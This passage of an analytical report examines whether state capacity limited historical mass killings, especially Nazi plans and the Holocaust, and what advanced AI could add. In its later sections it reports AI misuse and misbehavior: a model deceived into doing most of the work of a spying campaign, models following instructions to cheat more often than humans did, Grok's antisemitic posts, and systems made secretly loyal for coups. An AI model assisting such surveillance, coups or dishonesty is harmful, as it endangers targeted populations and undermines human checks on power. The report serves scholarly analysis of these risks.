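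Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, tested the onset of mass killing and its severity separately. He found that upheavals such as civil war predicted both better than the concentration of power in a state did. But a government with concentrated power can still have little reach, so this is not a direct test of capacity.

Early scholars of genocide, thinking of the Holocaust, believed that a government needed a strong bureaucracy to commit mass murder, while later scholars saw a strong bureaucracy as an obstacle. Uzonyi (2020), in *Bureaucratic quality and the severity of genocide and politicide*, finds that stronger bureaucracies made campaigns already under way more severe. The result does not depend on the German case and also appears in poorer states.

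This comparison supports premise 2 better than the studies of onset do, because every government in it had already decided to kill, so capacity could affect only what happened next. But the evidence is still observational. A government with a good bureaucracy may also choose larger groups to attack, and its higher death toll would then partly reflect its aims.

Chae finds that state capacity tends to increase the number of victims in autocracies and reduce it in democracies, the same pattern as for onset. Studies that use income seem to suggest the opposite. Hoeffler reports that richer countries had fewer and smaller mass killings in data from 1820 to 1998. But rich countries are also more likely to be democracies, and the effects of income and democracy are hard to separate statistically.

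### The same program in different countries

The Holocaust allows a different comparison, because one regime tried to kill the Jews of many countries within a few years. Its aims differed too little between those countries to explain much of the variation in death rates, but differences in what it was able to do in each country can explain it.

In *Accounting for Genocide* (1979), the sociologist Helen Fein compared the share of Jews killed in about 20 countries and regions under German control or influence. The strength of SS control and of prewar antisemitic movements explained most of the variation. Jews were more likely to survive where national authorities or the main church resisted early. SS control measures the killers' reach, so Fein's result supports the view that more reach meant more deaths. But the SS took the most control in Poland and the occupied Soviet lands, where it was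 also the most violent from the start, and these effects are hard to separate with so few cases.

Timothy Snyder, in *Black Earth* (2015), argues that Jews were in the greatest danger where Germany or the Soviet Union had destroyed their state. He estimates that Jews there had about a 1 in 20 chance of surviving, compared with about 1 in 2 where a state remained. Citizenship gave people some protection, and a surviving government had laws, diplomats and interests that the SS had to consider. Snyder compares Estonia, where the Germans and local police killed nearly all the Jews they found, with Denmark, where nearly all Jews survived.

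The states Snyder discusses were the victims' own, and their destruction removed an obstacle to German power, so his explanation does not mean that the killers needed less capacity than Fein thought. One difficulty for it is that the Germans treated Eastern Europe far more brutally in general. Another is that surviving states could also be deadly. Romania's army and police killed huge numbers of Jews, and in 1942 Slovakia's government handed over nearly 60,000 to the Germans.

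Hollander (2017), in *Hegemony and the Holocaust*, agrees that a surviving government could protect Jews, even when it collaborated. Senior officials who stayed in their country and helped Germany militarily and economically could sometimes get it to accept less than full deportation in return. They did not always do this out of sympathy, since deporting local Jews could also be unpopular.

A working administration gave its leaders something to bargain with, but the Germans could also use it for their own ends. The bargain could also collapse, as it did in Hungary in 1944. Officials in such administrations had good reason to exaggerate how much they had resisted. In *The Banality of Judgment*, Hollander describes interviewing Maurice Papon, a French official convicted of helping to deport about 1,500 Jews, mostly from Bordeaux.

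### Registers in the Netherlands, Belgium and France

Germany occupied the Netherlands, Belgium and France within a few weeks in 1940 and began mass deportations from all three in the same year, 1942. Even so, the results were very different. These are approximate figures:

| Country | Jews living there | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 102,000 | 73% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% |
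| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% |

Population registers are one popular explanation. Dutch towns kept a card for every resident, and an official, Jacobus Lentz, had designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the Germans ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did, including some the Germans classed as partly Jewish. Amsterdam city officials then drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews.

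But France and Belgium made lists of Jews too. In July 1942 the Paris police set out with about 27,000 cards from a register of Jews and arrested about 13,000 people. Warnings had leaked, and many people had left the addresses on their cards.

Differences within countries also suggest that registers were not the main cause. All Dutch towns used similar records, yet the survival rate varied widely between them. Robert Braun's *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019) finds that Jews in the Low Countries were more likely to get help near churches whose members were a local minority. In Belgium, the Germans deported about two-thirds of the Jews of Antwerp but just over a third of those of Brussels. Antwerp's police helped with the roundups in the summer of 1942, while the authorities in Brussels refused to.

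The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries in detail, put more weight on how the deportations were run. In the Netherlands the German police could act fairly freely and kept the trains running through 1943. In France the Germans depended on the French police, who became less willing to help after church leaders protested in the summer of 1942. France was also much larger and had an Italian occupation zone until September 1943. The Dutch registers probably did speed up the deportations, but mostly because an administration and police force were there to act on them.

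### Scott's four conditions

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) reproduces the Amsterdam map as an example of what he calls legibility, meaning how easily a state can see and sort its people. Scott, a political scientist, wanted to explain why governments' great schemes to improve society so often ended in disaster. His cases include Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages. He argues that the worst disasters required four things together:

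1. A state that has made its people and land legible, through maps, registers and standard names.
2. A "high-modernist" ideology, by which he means great confidence that experts can redesign society.
3. An authoritarian government willing and able to use its full power of coercion to carry out the design.
4. A society too weak to resist.

Legibility is a form of state capacity. So is the ability to use force, which is part of the third condition, but the willingness to use it is a matter of intent. The weakness of the victims' society reduces how much capacity the state needs, but is not itself a state capacity.

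Generalplan Ost had a high-modernist design and an authoritarian government behind it. But around Zamość, the population was only partly legible to the state and only partly helpless. Scott also points out that Amsterdam's map of where its Jews lived could in principle have helped a government feed them. A register lets a government do more to a particular group, but it doesn't determine whether the government will help or harm them.

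Scott wrote mostly about schemes that failed because planners understood too little of local life, not about plans to kill. Better records might have made some of those schemes less harmful, but they would hardly make a plan less harmful when its purpose is to remove the people listed in them.

### What the datasets miss

The statistical results on capacity are hard to interpret, partly because researchers often use national income or tax revenue as a stand-in for it. An oil-rich state can have a high income but collect little tax, because it has no need to. Hoeffler notes that oil producers tend to have weaker institutions. Income would also understate the reach of Rwanda's government. A national average hides how much easier it was for Germany to find Jews in Amsterdam than Polish peasants around Zamość.

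Harff also had few cases. Statisticians often recommend at least ten events per variable in a model like hers, and she had 35 genocides for six variables. Only three of the six variables met the usual standard of statistical significance.

The number of deaths needed to enter a dataset also varies enormously:

| Source | Deaths needed for inclusion |
|---|---|
| Harff | No minimum |
| Chae | 25 |
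| Early Warning Project | 1,000 within a year |
| Valentino and colleagues | More than 50,000 |

Harff counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran as genocide because the regime aimed to destroy the group. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) also requires that an armed group killed people because they belonged to a particular group, but it sets a minimum number of deaths. For 14 of the 37 episodes on Harff's full list, the highest estimate is below 50,000 deaths.

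When a study sets a high minimum death toll for mass killing, an effect of state capacity on scale can look like an effect on onset. Suppose a weak government and a strong one both try to destroy a minority, and they kill 30,000 and 100,000 people respectively. A study with a minimum of 50,000 deaths would count only the strong state as having begun a mass killing, while one with a minimum of 1,000 would count both, and the difference would appear in the number of dead.

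The most serious problem for premise 2 is that no dataset includes unrealized plans. A regime that wanted to kill a minority but could not do so looks the same in the data as one that never considered it. This can hide even a large effect of capacity, as an invented example shows:

| | Weak states | Strong states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 | 100 |
| Planned mass killing | 20 | 4 |
| Carried it out | 2 | 2 |
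| Share of plans carried out | 10% | 50% |

Strong states were five times as likely to carry out their plans, but they made fewer plans, perhaps because more strong states were democracies. There were therefore two killings in each group, and a researcher who counted only the killings would wrongly conclude that capacity made no difference. If strong states had made more plans, the same count could have overstated the effect of capacity.

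To correct this, researchers would need a list of regimes that seriously planned mass killing, including those that never began the killing. Even a careful list would be incomplete, since many plans stay secret unless the regime falls.

### Whether more means would have brought more killing

Premise 2 requires only that rulers who already wanted to kill would have killed more people with greater means. Most studies of onset do not test this, because they mix such rulers with rulers who did not want to kill. Their weak results for capacity are therefore not much evidence against the premise. Uzonyi's finding on bureaucracies and the comparison of occupied countries are more relevant, and both support the premise.

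Whether a state with more capacity kills more people depends on why its ruler kills. Harff distinguishes ideological genocides, in which leaders want to rid society of a group, from retributive ones, in which they destroy the supporters of a rebellion. *A New Look at Weak State Conditions and Genocide Risk* (2015) models a threatened regime that divides its resources between fighting rebels and killing civilians. Added resources could go to either, but if they let the regime defeat the rebels, it has less reason to attack civilians. Defeating rebels would not remove the motive of a regime that wants to eliminate a group for ideological reasons.

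The German settlement plans fit another type, which Harff takes from Fein: "developmental" genocide, in which a state destroys people who stand in the way of settling or exploiting their land. Nearly all the cases since 1955 are ideological or retributive, so the statistical studies include almost no cases like Generalplan Ost. Most of the cases also involve governments killing people in their own country, while the SS planned to empty land it had just conquered.

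The best evidence for the premise therefore comes from the Holocaust, but it supports the premise only if "means" includes police willing to carry out orders. In Brussels in the summer of 1942, the Germans already had trains and lists of Jews, so more trains would have made little difference. They lacked a local police force willing to make the arrests, which they had in Antwerp.

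## Which missing means advanced AI could supply

AI would have helped the Germans in Brussels only by replacing the police who refused to make arrests for them. Software can already do some of the work of clerks and analysts, but arresting people, guarding them and bringing in a harvest require people or machines that someone has to build.

### Who argues from history to AI

Althaus and co-authors make the most detailed historical argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of people into good and evil groups, and readiness to use any violence. They list 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million. They consider fanaticism a major cause of all of these ten except King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the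 First World War.

Althaus and his co-authors also sorted the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths by who did the killing. Fanatical actors account for 69 percent of those deaths and totalitarian regimes for 60 percent, with a large overlap. They say they are not historians and many of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count all deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, including those from hunger and disease, but leave out some 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward because they think he did not intend them.

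They focus on intentional deaths because they think such deaths show what the killers valued for its own sake. They argue that as technology gives people more control over the world, fewer people will die of hunger and disease, and a larger share of the remaining harm will be deliberate. They add that a fanatic who controlled a superintelligent AI could do enormous damage without first taking over a state.

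The argument is weakest where it infers from intentional deaths that a ruler has a lasting aim to kill. Backe knew that millions would starve, but his aim was to take their grain. The SS murdered Jews even when it needed their labor. A death count doesn't distinguish these cases, but a ruler who kills to get something may stop when he can get it more easily another way.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on personality instead. They note that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and argue that such people could do far more harm with advanced AI. Personality explains less about plans like Generalplan Ost, which several offices drafted and revised over years.

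In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could become permanent. In a preview published on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. Caplan worries that new technology could help a regime survive the death of its leader. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

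*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how someone might use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to him, or a developer could secretly make the systems loyal to himself.

This report applies these arguments to unrealized atrocity plans, though none of them relies on such plans. The application is an inference from their premises, mainly the claim that a ruler's aims predict what he will do with more power. If that is true, a serious plan is evidence of what a ruler would do with more power. Death counts omit this evidence, since they don't include the 31 million people in the RSHA draft. But the inference also requires that AI would remove whatever stopped the plan.

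### People to carry it out

The SS would have needed to run seven operations the size of Zamość at once to reach the RSHA's yearly rate. Running all seven with the men it used for one would have meant automating six-sevenths of the work. If paperwork was a fifth of the work, automating all the paperwork would have let the same men remove only 25 percent more people.

The effect of AI on personnel therefore depends mainly on machines that can act in the physical world. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, fewer than the roughly 20,000 men in Hungary's gendarmerie in 1944. Armed drones are far more common. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of them, but both armies still need large numbers of soldiers to hold ground. A drone can threaten or kill people, but it cannot feed them, guard them for months or put them on a train.

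These numbers could grow quickly, but a ruler would need factories, chips and energy to build such a force. Foreign governments can restrict some of these, though they can't easily stop him from using software he already has.

### Finding people and running the operation

AI is already better suited to finding people. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing transport bookings with police records. The request is evidence that someone wanted such a system, but it does not show anyone built it.

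Police in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, had used an older system of this kind for years. Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees the system had flagged, many of them for lawful behavior. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year while it was expanding this surveillance, so the authorities weren't using the system to reduce police numbers. Better information gave the police more people to detain, and they needed more staff to detain and guard them.

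Current systems of this kind may not tell a fighter from a farmer reliably enough for an army that wants to obey the laws of war, but a ruler who is willing to punish a whole village can tolerate many such mistakes.

Some of this would have mattered around Zamość, where the police often did not know where families had gone. It would have mattered less in the Netherlands or Rwanda, where officials already knew who lived where.

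AI can also replace some of the staff who plan and coordinate an operation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The work was done entirely on computers, so it is good evidence about office work but weak evidence about physical operations.

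Even the office work of the German plans would not have been easy to automate, because much of the delay came from disputes over authority. Hans Frank already knew how many people Himmler wanted to send him and still refused to take them, so software that reported the number would not have given him new information. In an interview for *The Nazi killing mentality*, Tooze gives the planners' distance from the consequences as one reason the Hunger Plan did not work. Planners who left more of the details to software might have been even more distant from those consequences.

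Easier planning would also make future drafts harder to interpret. Meyer's plans took well-paid experts years of work, which is some evidence that the SS valued the plans. An official with a good AI system could produce a similar document in an afternoon, so its existence would be much weaker evidence of what his government meant to do.

### Doing without the victims' labor

Germany's need for labor gave some protection to Polish peasants and, later, to Soviet prisoners. If machines had done their work, both groups would have lost that protection. Replacing human labor might do more than any other change AI could bring to turn a postponed plan into an active one.

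But these people grew food, mined coal and repaired railways, and language models can't do any of that. A ruler would need a heavily automated economy before he could treat millions of workers as unnecessary. Automation would probably replace office workers sooner than peasants, so groups that do physical work might keep their protection longer.

The SS murdered Jewish workers whom the army wanted to keep, so people's labor did not always protect them. Automation would therefore make the most difference to groups a regime dislikes but finds useful, and much less to groups it is already determined to kill.

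### Military strength and time

Germany's defeat ended its plans for the East, and British sea power stopped the Madagascar plan. AI would have removed these obstacles only if it had helped Germany win. AI gives an army no advantage over an enemy that improves equally fast, and the army must also turn any advantage into ships, aircraft and ammunition.

Time is different because a regime can gain it without defeating anyone abroad. Even after a victory, the SS might not have had the decades it planned for. Althaus and co-authors point out that internal protest did not bring down the most extreme regimes of the last century. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and the Khmer Rouge. They suggest that AI could strengthen such governments through surveillance and propaganda, and might eventually keep a dictator alive or preserve his values after his death.

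A regime that felt safer might not kill less. *The totalitarian threat* argues that only a small part of totalitarian governments' brutality was necessary to keep them in power, and that most of it served to change how people behaved. If that is right, greater security would not remove the main motive for brutality. Still, Soviet killing fell sharply after 1953 while the Communist Party remained firmly in control, so a change of leader can matter as much as a change of system.

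AI can speed up planning, but it can't make crops ripen or children grow up faster. The settlement plans depended on German families filling the land, and 30 years is a short time for that.

Applied to the historical cases, these judgments look like this:

| Plan | What held it back | Could AI have removed that? |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsions from annexed Poland | No place to send people, then no trains | No; software cannot create housing, food or trains |
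| Madagascar | British control of the sea | Only by helping Germany defeat Britain |
| Zamość | Too few police | Partly; it could find people more easily than hold them |
| Settlement of the East | Too few Germans | No; machines could farm the land, but the planners wanted German families there |
| Hunger Plan in occupied cities | Too few troops, and commanders' choices | Partly, but only with large numbers of machines |
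| Deportation of Hungary's Jews | Need for Hungarian cooperation | Only if machines could replace the gendarmes |
| Germs on Japan's balloons | Fear of retaliation | No; the United States could still have burned Japan's rice |

### Whether human reluctance was a limit

People who worry about AI and power often point out that soldiers can refuse an order, while a machine might not. This concern is well founded for coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. But the evidence gives much less reason to expect soldiers to refuse orders to commit an atrocity, where the victims are usually outsiders to them.

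Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of just under 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from the Hamburg area. On 13 July 1942 the battalion received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept that day, and he told the older men that anyone who did not feel up to the task could step out.

About a dozen men opted out before the shooting began. Others asked to stop after it had started, or stayed out of sight. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting, while the rest killed about 1,500 people by evening. His evidence comes mostly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so the true share may have been lower.

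Because of the men's distress, their superiors gave more of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners, and used the battalion mainly to clear ghettos and force people onto trains to Treblinka. Most of the men found this easier because they no longer had to do the killing themselves. By the end of 1943, the battalion had taken part in the deaths of at least 83,000 Jews.

The SS could therefore manage individual reluctance, but refusal by a whole institution was much harder to overcome, as the Germans found in Brussels and Budapest. Using AI to replace an uncooperative police force would matter far more than using it to replace the few men who opted out of the shooting at Józefów.

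### What machines might do to the people who remain

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that handing killing to machines also changes the people who give the orders. They study autonomous weapons, by which they mean systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Supporters of such weapons say they could reduce war crimes because a machine feels no anger or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst crimes were cold and systematic, and that machines would make this kind more likely.

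They take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- Authorization: someone in authority approves the violence, so the person who commits it feels less responsible.
- Routinization: the work becomes a series of small tasks, with few moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanization: the killers stop seeing their victims as people to whom moral rules apply.

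Operators of autonomous weapons may defer to a system whose reasoning they can't follow. They may have only seconds to object, and the system presents its targets as data. Earlier examples include the American use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, which rewarded units for killing as many suspected enemies as possible.

Renic and Schwarz say they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide. Their historical cases also show that people can reach this state without AI, as Battalion 101 did. So their argument is stronger for armies that show some restraint than for a regime like Himmler's, which had little restraint to lose.

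An experiment gives some support to their view of how delegation affects people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could have a machine report for them and give it only a general goal, such as maximizing profit, no more than 16 percent stayed fully honest. Language models also followed instructions to cheat much more often than human assistants did.

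Cheating for small sums is very far from killing, but the result resembles Kershaw's account of officials who acted on Hitler's vague wishes. An AI system that tries to guess what its user wants could likewise let a ruler get what he wants without giving explicit orders.

### If AI brings abundance

AI might make societies so rich that rulers lose their reasons for killing. The Hunger Plan began with a food shortage, and SS planners thought Germany needed more farmland. West Germany later prospered through trade, industry and better harvests, on much less land than the Reich held in 1937. A richer society may also produce fewer fanatics, since movements like the Nazis gained support during economic crises.

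But these leaders rejected the alternatives they had. Hitler discussed higher crop yields and foreign trade in *Mein Kampf* and dismissed both in favor of conquest. Backe's staff rejected a small cut in everyone's ration. Abundance would probably have weakened the case for the Hunger Plan within the German government, where some officials cared mainly about food. It would have done little to protect the Jews, whom the regime killed even at an economic cost.

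### If the victims' defenders have AI too

A single ruler might not control all advanced AI. Althaus and co-authors cite a January 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 74 percent chance that several powers would coexist in a world with transformative AI. Democracies also hold most of the world's wealth, and most leading AI companies are American.

This is a good reply where a plan requires conquering a neighbor. Poland would have been much safer in 1939 with an army as advanced as Germany's. The reply is weaker where a ruler already controls the victims, as Stalin controlled the Chechens and Pol Pot controlled Cambodia's peasants. If AI makes countries easier to defend, it could even protect such a ruler from the kind of foreign invasion that ended earlier atrocities. North Korea's nuclear weapons already make outside intervention extremely dangerous.

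People in such a country could also use AI, for example to share warnings. But their government would control the power supply, the networks and most of the computers.

### If AI systems refuse

Developers train many current models to refuse harmful requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to also make models that refuse to help anyone with a coup. If every capable system refused to help with an atrocity, a ruler would again need thousands of willing people.

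There are three difficulties. First, users can deceive a model, as the group in Anthropic's 2025 report did by disguising the purpose of its work. Second, a ruler can use a model that someone else trained differently. A model's behavior can vary greatly. In July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", though xAI evidently did not want this. Third, a government can pressure the company that sets the rules.

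A 2026 dispute in the United States was largely about such pressure. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the company could not in good conscience accept the department's terms. He did not rule them out in the future.

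The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

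In this case a company refused to change a contract, so we can infer little about whether a model would refuse an order. Nobody involved was proposing an atrocity, either. But Anthropic did turn down a powerful customer at considerable cost, and the customer quickly found another supplier. Anthropic could also appeal to independent courts, which a company in a dictatorship could not do.

Some researchers propose AI that follows the law, whatever its user wants. Dictators can often change the law, but they don't always do so. Hitler never legalized the murder of disabled people, and in 1940 the judge Lothar Kreyssig objected that the killings were illegal. The justice ministry forced him into retirement. A model that raised the same objection would need protection from being replaced.

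### If today's rulers are different

Few present governments resemble the one that drew up Generalplan Ost. Althaus and co-authors name only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together, these states have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Althaus and co-authors describe China's leaders as authoritarian but much more pragmatic than Mao, and they expect open societies to keep an advantage in science because fanatics reject inconvenient evidence.

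This is a serious objection to the word "similar" in the argument's conclusion. We can't infer from a plan made in 1942 how likely someone like Himmler is to gain power again. But political change can be fast. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and the Khmer Rouge were a small guerrilla movement less than ten years before they took Phnom Penh.

How much this matters depends on when AI can replace police and workers as well as clerks. Althaus and co-authors think transformative AI could arrive by 2030. The character of today's governments is fairly good evidence about who will control it at first if it arrives that soon, but much weaker evidence if machines that can do physical work take several more decades to spread.
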